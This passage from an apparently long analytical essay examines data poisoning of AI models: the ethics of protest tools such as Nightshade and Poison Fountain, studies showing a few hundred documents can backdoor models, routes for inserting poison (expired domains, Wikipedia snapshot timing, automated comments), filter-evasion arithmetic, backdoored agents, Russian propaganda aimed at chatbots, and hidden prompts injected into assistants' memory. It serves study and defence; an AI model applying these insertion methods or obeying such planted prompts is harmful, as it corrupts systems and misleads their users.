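If all four are true, poisoning may be justified even where it is illegal. It is unclear whether poisoning is illegal. Stuff notes that criminal penalties may apply under American or British computer misuse laws, and that interfering with a model would probably breach the company's terms of service. But an artist who alters a picture and posts it on a personal website may not be breaking any law, and would then not need to justify the act as civil disobedience.

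The academics appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that civil disobedience can help stabilise a constitutional system. But in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defined it as a public act by people who accept the legal consequences to show their fidelity to the law. Rosa Parks broke the rule publicly and was arrested. The organisers of Poison Fountain, however, are anonymous, and poisoned data generally works only if the developer doesn't recognise it. Some philosophers, such as Candice Delmas, defend covert resistance under the name "uncivil disobedience". Poisoners could appeal to that tradition instead, but they would lose some of the respectability of an association with Rawls and Parks.

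The case against scraping rests on consent and lost income. Thomson, an Australian researcher in visual communication, describes data poisoning as a solution to "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users". Critics in Britain have called generative AI industrial-scale theft that threatens a creative sector worth £124.6 billion and more than 2.4 million jobs. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026) describes how websites lose visitors and revenue when AI tools use their content without sending readers back.

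On the other side, Tori Noble argues on Techdirt, a technology policy site, that automated access to public pages is one of the main benefits of an open web. Journalists use scraping to investigate discrimination, and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old websites. Noble grants that AI crawlers can overload a site and that publishers' economic worries are understandable. The disagreement is partly about whether permission to read a page includes permission to train on it. An artist can welcome the Internet Archive's crawler and still object to one that collects their drawings to train a model that will compete with them. Even if scraping is wrong, that does little to justify Poison Fountain, whose organisers object to machine intelligence itself and would still object if the companies paid for every word.

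The alternatives to poisoning have weaknesses. Many sites publish a file that asks crawlers to stay out, but crawlers can ignore it. The Nightshade researchers say their tool doesn't depend on model trainers' goodwill. Lawsuits are slow and expensive for a single artist, though they can succeed. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors. But that case concerned pirated copies of books, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so it offers limited help to people who object to the training itself.

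Defenders of poisoning claim that nothing else works, and the alternative that most weakens this claim is blocking AI crawlers. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to do so. Blocking doesn't recover pages that crawlers have already copied, and artists who post on someone else's platform may have no control over what it allows. The claim is therefore fairly strong for some artists, but much weaker for the website owners who take part in Poison Fountain. To send poisoned pages only to AI crawlers, an owner must be able to tell them from human visitors. An owner who can do that can usually block the crawlers instead, so poisoning adds little protection for the site.

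The weakest premise in the argument for poisoning is that the harm falls on the companies. *Data Leverage* observes that poisoning generally has to affect a technology company's other users to harm the company. A company loses money from a bad model because people get bad answers and leave. By then, a student may have copied a false date into an essay, or a programmer may have put broken code into a hospital's booking system. The Monash academics acknowledge that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could contribute to the harms it is meant to resist. One of their own historical examples has the same problem, because the hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls spoiled the guests' coffee.

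TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the hope that AI systems will become too frustrating to trust, and warns of collateral damage. That hope depends on users noticing the errors. People could easily see that the president had not died of rabies, but a subtle mistake in code or medical advice could hurt someone without making them trust the system any less. Poisoning may also hurt the wrong developers, because a large company can afford to clean its data or license better data, while a university group that trains on public archives may not be able to.

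Poisoning might work by deterrence. If developers believe that scraped pictures are risky and buy licensed ones instead, artists get what they want and no user sees a poisoned answer. This is the theory behind Nightshade, and it is sound in principle. But deterrence requires developers to find the threat credible, and tools that remove the poison have made it less credible.

**Is poisoning proportionate?** Poisoning is non-violent, and an artist who alters their own picture is responding mildly to having it taken without permission. This harms only models whose developers took the picture, although the people who use those models had no say. Fabricating news or serving bad code to every crawler is harder to defend, because the poisoner can't control who collects the material or how they use it, and can't take it back after a model has been trained on it.

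Wilkowski doubts that these methods count as resistance. The attacks mostly have a small reach, companies respond by improving their defences, and the quality of AI output, which makes it a threat to creative workers, keeps rising. This makes the attacks harder to defend as proportionate, because it's difficult to justify risks to bystanders with benefits that probably won't arrive.

Poison Fountain's organisers could answer that almost any harm is small compared with human extinction. That is true if they are right about the danger, but it doesn't show that their method reduces it. Developers who find that the web has become unreliable may spend more on private data and continue building AI systems. If some of the poison does get through, it may make a powerful system less predictable, which conflicts with the organisers' aim.

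## How much damage an attacker with few resources can do

Protesters and pranksters can do serious harm only if a small amount of text can change a large model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, recent experiments suggest that a few samples can poison language models "of any size". Anyone can write on the public web, so it seems that almost anyone can now poison a chatbot that millions of people use.

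For an attacker with few resources to do damage, a single attack has to meet four conditions. A few poisoned documents must be enough, an outsider must be able to put them where developers collect data, the documents must survive the developers' filters, and the model must learn to do something harmful. Researchers have found some evidence for each condition, but mostly from a different attack for each one.

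### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of pre-training usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look fairly safe. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones learned from proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular trigger phrase.

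The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as success, and 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Larger models probably needed no more poisoned documents because they learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text.

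The same pattern appeared in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a form of post-training, so that a model would comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

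Larger models may even be easier to poison. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), by Bowen and colleagues, compared 24 models and found that larger ones generally picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster, though Google's Gemma 2 models seemed to do the opposite. Both studies poisoned post-training data, which an outsider usually can't reach, so they are better evidence about how models learn than about what one person could do to a commercial chatbot.

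*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can even strengthen the poison's effect, at least in small models. "Near-constant" therefore describes Souly and colleagues' results well, but it isn't a general rule.

It also applies only to attackers who want to teach a model one specific response. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied what happens when someone tries to make a model worse in general. They trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one with a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its text corrupted, and compared how well the two predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed

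$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ vary with the size of the model and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues prove that under standard smoothness assumptions $a$ would generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents in their experiments weren't whole numbers. But for any positive exponent, a fixed amount of poison does less and less damage as the training set grows. That is a problem for Poison Fountain, whose errors are all different.

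### Getting documents into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could be certain of getting material into some datasets. Some image datasets only list web addresses, and the domain names can expire when their owners stop paying for them. Anyone who buys an expired domain controls what later users of the dataset download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets of captioned images.

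About 40,000 pictures make up 0.01% of LAION-400M, far more than a targeted attack needs. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. Those pictures were all on domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model misclassified their chosen image in 60% of trials. They also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already tried this and found none.

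The datasets' maintainers have since made the attack harder. Six of the ten datasets now come with checksums, so a downloader can reject any picture that has changed. Carlini and colleagues added checksum verification to the most popular download tool. However, three datasets that appeared after their warning had no checksums. Checking also loses a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original files. A developer who rejected every mismatch would have thrown away 1.8 million pictures, most of which the websites had probably just resized or compressed.

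The $60 price is for pictures, but language models learn mostly from text. For text, Carlini and colleagues studied malicious edits made to Wikipedia shortly before a snapshot. Without editing anything, they estimated that an attacker could get a malicious edit into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English articles, though they conceded that editing limits and user bans would probably prevent anyone from reaching this figure. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would need to make about 3,800 malicious edits within roughly a day, which Wikipedia's volunteers would probably notice.

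A low-level attacker might do more harm to a model for a language with few speakers than to a leading English chatbot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 8.2% of the median non-English Wikipedia and 25.3% of the most vulnerable one, and developers of multilingual models tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

Wikipedia is also only a small part of modern training data. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked instead at the comment sections of ordinary websites. They posted nothing on real sites, but took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, put poisoned comments into their own copies, and ran these through the filters for Dolma 3. They estimated the chance that a given page would carry poison into the training set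 as

$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. The 190,000 pages include those with no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. However, the estimate doesn't account for spam protection that isn't visible in a page's code, and it assumes that the crawler returns after the attacker has posted.

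A bigger problem with combining this estimate with Souly and colleagues' result is that the poisoned comments were much shorter than the 250 documents. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or more than a thousand words. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

Real attempts to place text have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues examined eight public websites that members of Reddit communities had identified as serving text from poisoning tools or crawler traps. Common Crawl had stored such text from only three of them, all run by the tools' own developers. One of the others blocked AI crawlers, and another displayed its text in a way that Common Crawl didn't capture. An independent copy of Poison Fountain had left no record. The three successful sites contributed 564 different documents in six months, which is more than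 250, but nearly all were nonsense from crawler traps.

### What filters remove

Developers discard most of what they collect. The team that built the open language model *Olmo 3* (2025) started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering reduced these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original. Removing duplicates hinders an amateur who posts the same text in hundreds of places. But such filters target spam, repetition and broken text, so a fluent falsehood can pass, as Poison Fountain's faulty code did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

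Suppose a developer had a filter made specifically to catch poison. If a backdoor needs $k$ documents of $t$ tokens each, and the filter removes a fraction $d$ of all poisoned text, the attacker must get

$$T = \frac{k\,t}{1-d}$$

tokens into the data before filtering. Banerjee and Aarne use 250 documents of 1,150 tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison, which gives about 287 million tokens. They then imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters that learns from 100 trillion tokens. The attacker would need to supply only 0.00029% of this text. With a filter that removes 99%, the requirement falls to 29 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let through enough poison to compromise the model.

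This is true of an attacker who can produce 287 million tokens, but that takes 250,000 documents. The filter makes the attack a thousand times more work. An organisation could still do it, but a hobbyist with a few web pages could not. The poison would be hard to find because it is a tiny percentage of the corpus, but that percentage doesn't measure how hard the poison would be to insert.

Some details of the calculation also need adjusting. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, not 1,150, which raises the total to 420 million. The formula treats the filter as removing documents at random, but if all the poisoned documents look alike, a filter will probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Banerjee and Aarne also note that they assume the filter never removes clean text by mistake. In a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, a 1% false alarm rate would remove a trillion tokens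 of good data.

The assumption that 250 documents would still be enough is more doubtful. The hypothetical model is about 385 times as large as the biggest one Souly and colleagues tested, with a training set larger by the same factor, while their experiments covered only a 22-fold range of model sizes. Since 100 documents failed and 250 worked, the threshold at each size was between the two. It could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 from the smallest models to the largest without showing up in the experiments.

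If the threshold grows with model size $N$ as $N^{\beta}$, a 2.5-fold increase over a 22-fold range of sizes means that $\beta$ is about 0.3. A model another 385 times larger would then have a threshold about 6 times higher, or nearly 1,500 documents (1.5 million with the 99.9% filter). This estimate is closer to a worst case for the attacker than a best guess, because the backdoors were about equally strong at every size, which suggests a smaller exponent. Even 1,500 documents is far fewer than the roughly 96,000 the attacker would need before any filtering if the threshold grew in proportion to the training data.

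Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes this as a defence against poisoning. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison from texts meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. The 250-document result is for the first type of poison, which rewriting handles well.

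### From nonsense to a useful backdoor

A model that produces gibberish after a rare phrase is a nuisance. Ordinary users never see the gibberish, and anyone who does can tell at once that something is wrong. An attacker who knew the phrase could use it to embarrass the developer, but not to steal data or change anybody's mind.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors survive realistic post-training or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents, and that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In the experiment where the backdoor made the model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar judgement. Souly and colleagues' result makes poisoning more plausible, but it doesn't prove that 250 documents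 could make a leading model leak private data.

The closest follow-up is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a backdoor in computer-operating agents survived clean post-training. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used far more poison in that experiment, about 500,000 documents, as described in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, outsiders would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many.

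The 92.7% success rate was also for a trigger that occurs naturally in the victim's own requests. When the attacker had to plant the trigger in something the agent would read, the rate was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues then tried smaller amounts of poison with the planted trigger. With 2,500 documents, 1.4% of the test prompts led the agent to produce the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. With 20 times as many documents, the figure was 0.8%, so these numbers, each from a single training run, are clearly noisy. Still, the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, and a determined individual could write 2,500 documents with the help of a language model.

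Studies disagree about whether poisoning persists more in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the success rate rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they trained models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Before post-training, the largest poisoned model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the company the attacker favoured 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Afterwards, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%.

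The type of behaviour may explain the difference. Post-training probably changes how a model answers ordinary questions about companies, but it doesn't teach the model to ignore a trigger its developers don't know about. If so, low-level attackers who want to spread an opinion face a harder task than the backdoor results suggest. But neither research group tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

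An attacker can also do harm without a trigger, by teaching a model something false. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models. Scores on standard language tests didn't change.

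This is more worrying than gibberish because a patient may not recognise a false answer. But the increase is modest, and the dose is larger than it may appear. In a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, 0.001% is a billion tokens, or about 870,000 documents of the length that Banerjee and Aarne assume. The attacker might need much less if success depends on the share of text on one subject, as it did for Nightshade's pictures. Alber and colleagues' supplement shows that The Pile, the public dataset they used, often mentions common subjects such as strokes and blood pressure but rarely mentions particular medicines. False claims about an obscure drug would therefore face less competition from accurate text. However, most of the dataset's medical material comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical research that the public can't edit as they can a wiki.

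### Which defences raise the cost

Provenance records, which show where each document came from and when, are especially useful against low-level attackers because these attackers depend on places where anyone can write. A developer with good records can give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts. Graf and colleagues also suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text that strangers have added. But comment sections and forums contain a lot of ordinary human conversation, which developers want. Provenance records are also less useful against someone who publishes false material on their own respectable-looking website.

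Website owners can help by requiring people to log in, limiting how often they post, and moderating comments. WordPress, a system for running websites, powers 85.2% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' sample, so stricter default settings in WordPress could protect many sites at once. Owners already have a reason to take these steps because their readers dislike spam.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed changing how it makes snapshots. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a badly timed edit, since volunteers take about two and a half hours on average to find vandalism:

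$$1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 0.90$$

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Volunteers reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so this would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to a fifth. Neither measure would help much with neglected articles or languages with few editors, and an attacker who keeps restoring a deleted edit could make random timing less effective. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikipedia adopted either proposal. A developer could get some of the benefit without waiting for Wikipedia by comparing two snapshots and leaving out passages that appear in only one.

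Filters for poison are improving but remain imperfect. *TraceGuard* (2026), a method for collections of captioned pictures, looks for groups of examples that seem to push the model in the same direction. It suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 test configurations, but it also removed harmless examples from clean collections, and its developers call it a useful defence rather than a guarantee. Even an imperfect filter can hinder a low-level attacker. If it removes 90% of the poison, the attacker has to post ten times as much to get the same amount through, and someone posting by hand may give up.

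Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data, and recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. An operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures greatly reduce what an attacker gains from a backdoor, though they don't make one harder to plant. For medical answers, Alber and colleagues compared the model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. Such a check should also catch errors that a model makes on its own, so hospitals would have reason to use it even if nobody tried to poison their models.

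## Poisoning for money or propaganda by cheap means

Propagandists, sellers and criminals can use the same open websites and upload forms as protesters, but they want a specific result. A propagandist wants chatbots to repeat one government's account of a war, and a seller wants them to recommend one brand of vacuum cleaner. Some could afford much more than a hobbyist but may still choose cheap methods. Controlling a small part of a public dataset can cost as little as $60 a year, and publishing a web page is much less risky than breaking into a developer's network.

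### The Pravda network

The Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government officials on websites that look like independent news outlets. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* gives its size as about 150 sites, while *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about an open language model, gives it as more than 190. The operators keep adding new addresses, which may explain part of the difference.

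The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Pulse-Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), puts the 2024 figure lower, at about 6,000 a day, but reports as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the network's sites.

Hershkovitz also reports more than 1,900 links to the network's sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in the Russian edition and 580 in the Ukrainian. Some of the edits changed what articles said, for example by calling the 2022 invasion of Ukraine an "internal conflict". Hershkovitz concludes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", but the links show only that the network reached a source that developers use, not what any model learned from it.

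Researchers disagree about why the network exists. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that its real audience is machines. According to Ridl, a website about Russian politics, the group found about three million articles a year with almost no genuine traffic, and concluded that the main purpose was to get propaganda into training data. It called this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, agreed that chatbots were the target but described a different route. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to chatbots' "retrieved data".

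The lack of readers is weaker evidence than it seems. Automated sites are cheap to run, so their operators might keep them going even after failing to attract the human readers they wanted. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal on misinformation, points out that people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. According to Hershkovitz, the network's origins go back to 2014, and ChatGPT only came out in late 2022. The operators can't have had chatbots in mind from the start, though they may well have begun targeting them later.

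*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, calls it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models. The report notes that the English-language site gives crawlers a list of its pages. But publishers who want to appear in Google do this too. The operators may not have had to choose between influencing models and reaching people through search, since a single article can appear in a search engine, a Wikipedia footnote, a chatbot's search results and eventually a training set.

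### How often chatbots repeat the propaganda

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported testing ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time and debunked them 48.22% of the time, according to Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes an attempt to check this result a month later. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from two locations, in four separate sessions per chatbot at each location, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim as false.

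Later tests were mostly larger. In 2025, researchers at ISD asked chatbots 300 questions in five languages about the war. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the British think tank Demos examined how five models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned outlet founded by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tests two models on events that only Kremlin-aligned sites had reported. In *LLM grooming, measured*, a study from a NATO-accredited centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) asked four assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Greene and Shapiro (2026) ran the largest test, described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* They generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine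 and put them to five models.

| Test | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false stories, 10 chatbots | Repeated a falsehood | About 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416 answers | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| ISD | 300 questions | Cited Russian state-attributed material | 18% |
| Demos | 3,000 answers | Supported or amplified the sanctioned outlet's claims | About 17% |
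| GDI | 128 answers from each model | Repeated a contested claim, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5), 71% (Mistral Large) |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 answers | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 answers | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of questions. GDI's researchers looked for topics with no mainstream coverage, so they measured their 70% rate under the worst conditions they could find for a chatbot. Greene and Shapiro found a rate below 10% even for questions about the Kremlin's own narratives, and a lower rate still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

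The researchers also counted different things. GDI asked, for example, whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as repeating the claim, although a careful reader would not be misled. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. That is about 20% and 34% of all their answers, which is still a lot, but less alarming than 70%.

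Citations are an even less reliable measure, because a chatbot can cite a propaganda site to debunk it. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support a false claim. About a third of the 34 instead presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations. The rest came mostly from undisguised Russian state media and institutions. Exposure didn't rise before the election, so they attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants choose sources, not to a coordinated campaign. When a Russian speaker in Latvia sees Kremlin material, the more likely reason may therefore be that the chatbot searched for Russian pages, not that someone tried to trick it.

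A **data void** is a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* presents such gaps as an alternative to the grooming theory. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 responded to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to very specific questions that closely matched the network's stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. None responded to questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

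That doesn't follow if the propagandists are creating the voids themselves. Someone who invents a battle in an obscure village knows that no reputable newspaper will have covered it, so their own account may be the only one a chatbot can find. The study acknowledges that people can create voids artificially, and GDI's researchers think hostile states do. The pattern is good evidence that the network hasn't changed how chatbots describe the war in general, but poor evidence that nobody is manipulating the answers to narrower questions.

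### Whether anyone has poisoned the training data

None of these tests shows that the network changed a model through training. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has normally found it through a search. Demos calls what it studied "RAG poisoning", where RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents. NewsGuard also recorded chatbots' answers whether or not they cited a source, as did Greene and Shapiro, but researchers can't tell from an answer alone whether a claim came from a search or from the model's parameters. They could separate the two by turning off search and comparing models trained before and after a story appeared.

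AI systems that depend heavily on search may be more exposed. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard using false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

DFRLab's investigators checked Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used as training data, and found that it held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl has about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in the same crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. But their share could be much larger on a topic that few other people write about.

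The investigators then tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta whose parameters are public. They used the version without conversational post-training, gave it the opening sentence of an article, and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so they couldn't use it to test whether models learn from Pravda.

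They could test older propaganda. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But it couldn't reproduce material from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages, so getting into Common Crawl is clearly not enough to make a model reproduce a text. Common Crawl stored the pages of a group of Chinese propaganda sites without their text, because the sites load it in a way that Common Crawl doesn't capture.

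DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is true in the sense that the data contained propaganda. But a model that can complete an RT article from its first sentence might also be able to complete a newspaper's rebuttal, and the investigators didn't test which account a finished chatbot would give. Their comparison with the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study is also doubtful, because those documents created a backdoor, not an opinion.

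Developers can at least exclude the propaganda sites they know about. TildeOpen's developers removed EU-sanctioned domains and the Pravda network from their Russian-language data, and believed they were the first to filter state propaganda this way. NewsGuard objects that new domains can appear the next day and that the same falsehoods circulate elsewhere. GDI's researchers found some support for this objection when they blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites turned up for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to be conclusive.

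### Sellers who want a recommendation

Companies have long tried to rise in search results, and they have the same reason to influence chatbots, because customers ask chatbots what to buy. DFRLab found a commercial example while studying the Chinese sites. The public relations firms behind those sites also publish paid press releases, which load normally. When given the name of a company in one of these releases, Llama could reproduce its phone number and web address, so the promotional text had evidently entered the training data. But nothing suggests that the companies paid for the releases to influence chatbots, and a model that can reproduce a firm's phone number won't necessarily recommend the firm.

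Most deliberate attempts seem to use retrieval. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in 2023, found that changes such as adding quotations and statistics to a web page could raise its visibility in AI-written answers by up to 40%. This is ordinary marketing, not poisoning, if the page is accurate, but a fake independent review that a chatbot retrieves and repeats is closer to what the Pravda network does.

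In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a more aggressive method, which they called "AI recommendation poisoning". Companies hid prompts behind website features such as "Summarize with AI" buttons, instructing the visitor's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This is prompt injection aimed at the notes an assistant keeps about its user, and deleting the note should undo it. The researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, but they counted attempts, not how many customers received a biased recommendation.

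Sellers have good reason to prefer these methods to poisoning training data, which gives no quick feedback. With these methods, they can ask the chatbot the next day whether it recommends their product, and change the page if it doesn't.

### Altered malware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have dozens of antivirus products scan it. Antivirus companies also collect the uploads to improve their detectors, so one anonymous upload can reach many companies' training data.

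In 2020 researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Someone had used a program to generate many altered versions of a single sample and uploaded them within a short time. Many of these files wouldn't run, but several antivirus companies still classified them as that ransomware. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, lists the incident as a case of poisoned training data in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

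Nobody has publicly identified the uploader. A criminal might have hoped that detectors would learn the features of the broken files and become worse at recognising working ones. But a researcher curious about VirusTotal, or a prankster, could have left the same evidence. MITRE's account includes no measurement of whether detectors became less accurate. The incident is evidence that a stranger can put corrupted examples where commercial products learn from them, but it gives little information about who would want to do this or whether they would profit.

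### Doctored scientific datasets

Some companies would benefit if scientists reached the wrong conclusion. In the late 1960s the tobacco company Brown & Williamson set out to make the public doubt that smoking causes cancer, and one of its internal memos called doubt "our product". Companies that followed this approach paid for research, had employees or professional writers draft the papers, and recruited academics to sign them. This was expensive and required many people to keep quiet.

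In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested a much cheaper way to get a similar result. An attacker downloads a public dataset, changes it to support a false conclusion, and uploads the altered version to a site where researchers share data. A scientist then asks an AI agent to investigate the topic. If the agent finds the altered data and treats it as genuine, the scientist may unknowingly publish the attacker's conclusion as an independent finding.

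The researchers chose five topics: hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of AI tools on motivation. For each they made two altered datasets that pushed in opposite directions. They then gave three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) research requests that didn't mention any dataset. One researcher altered the data and another wrote the requests independently. With three wordings per topic and five repetitions, this made

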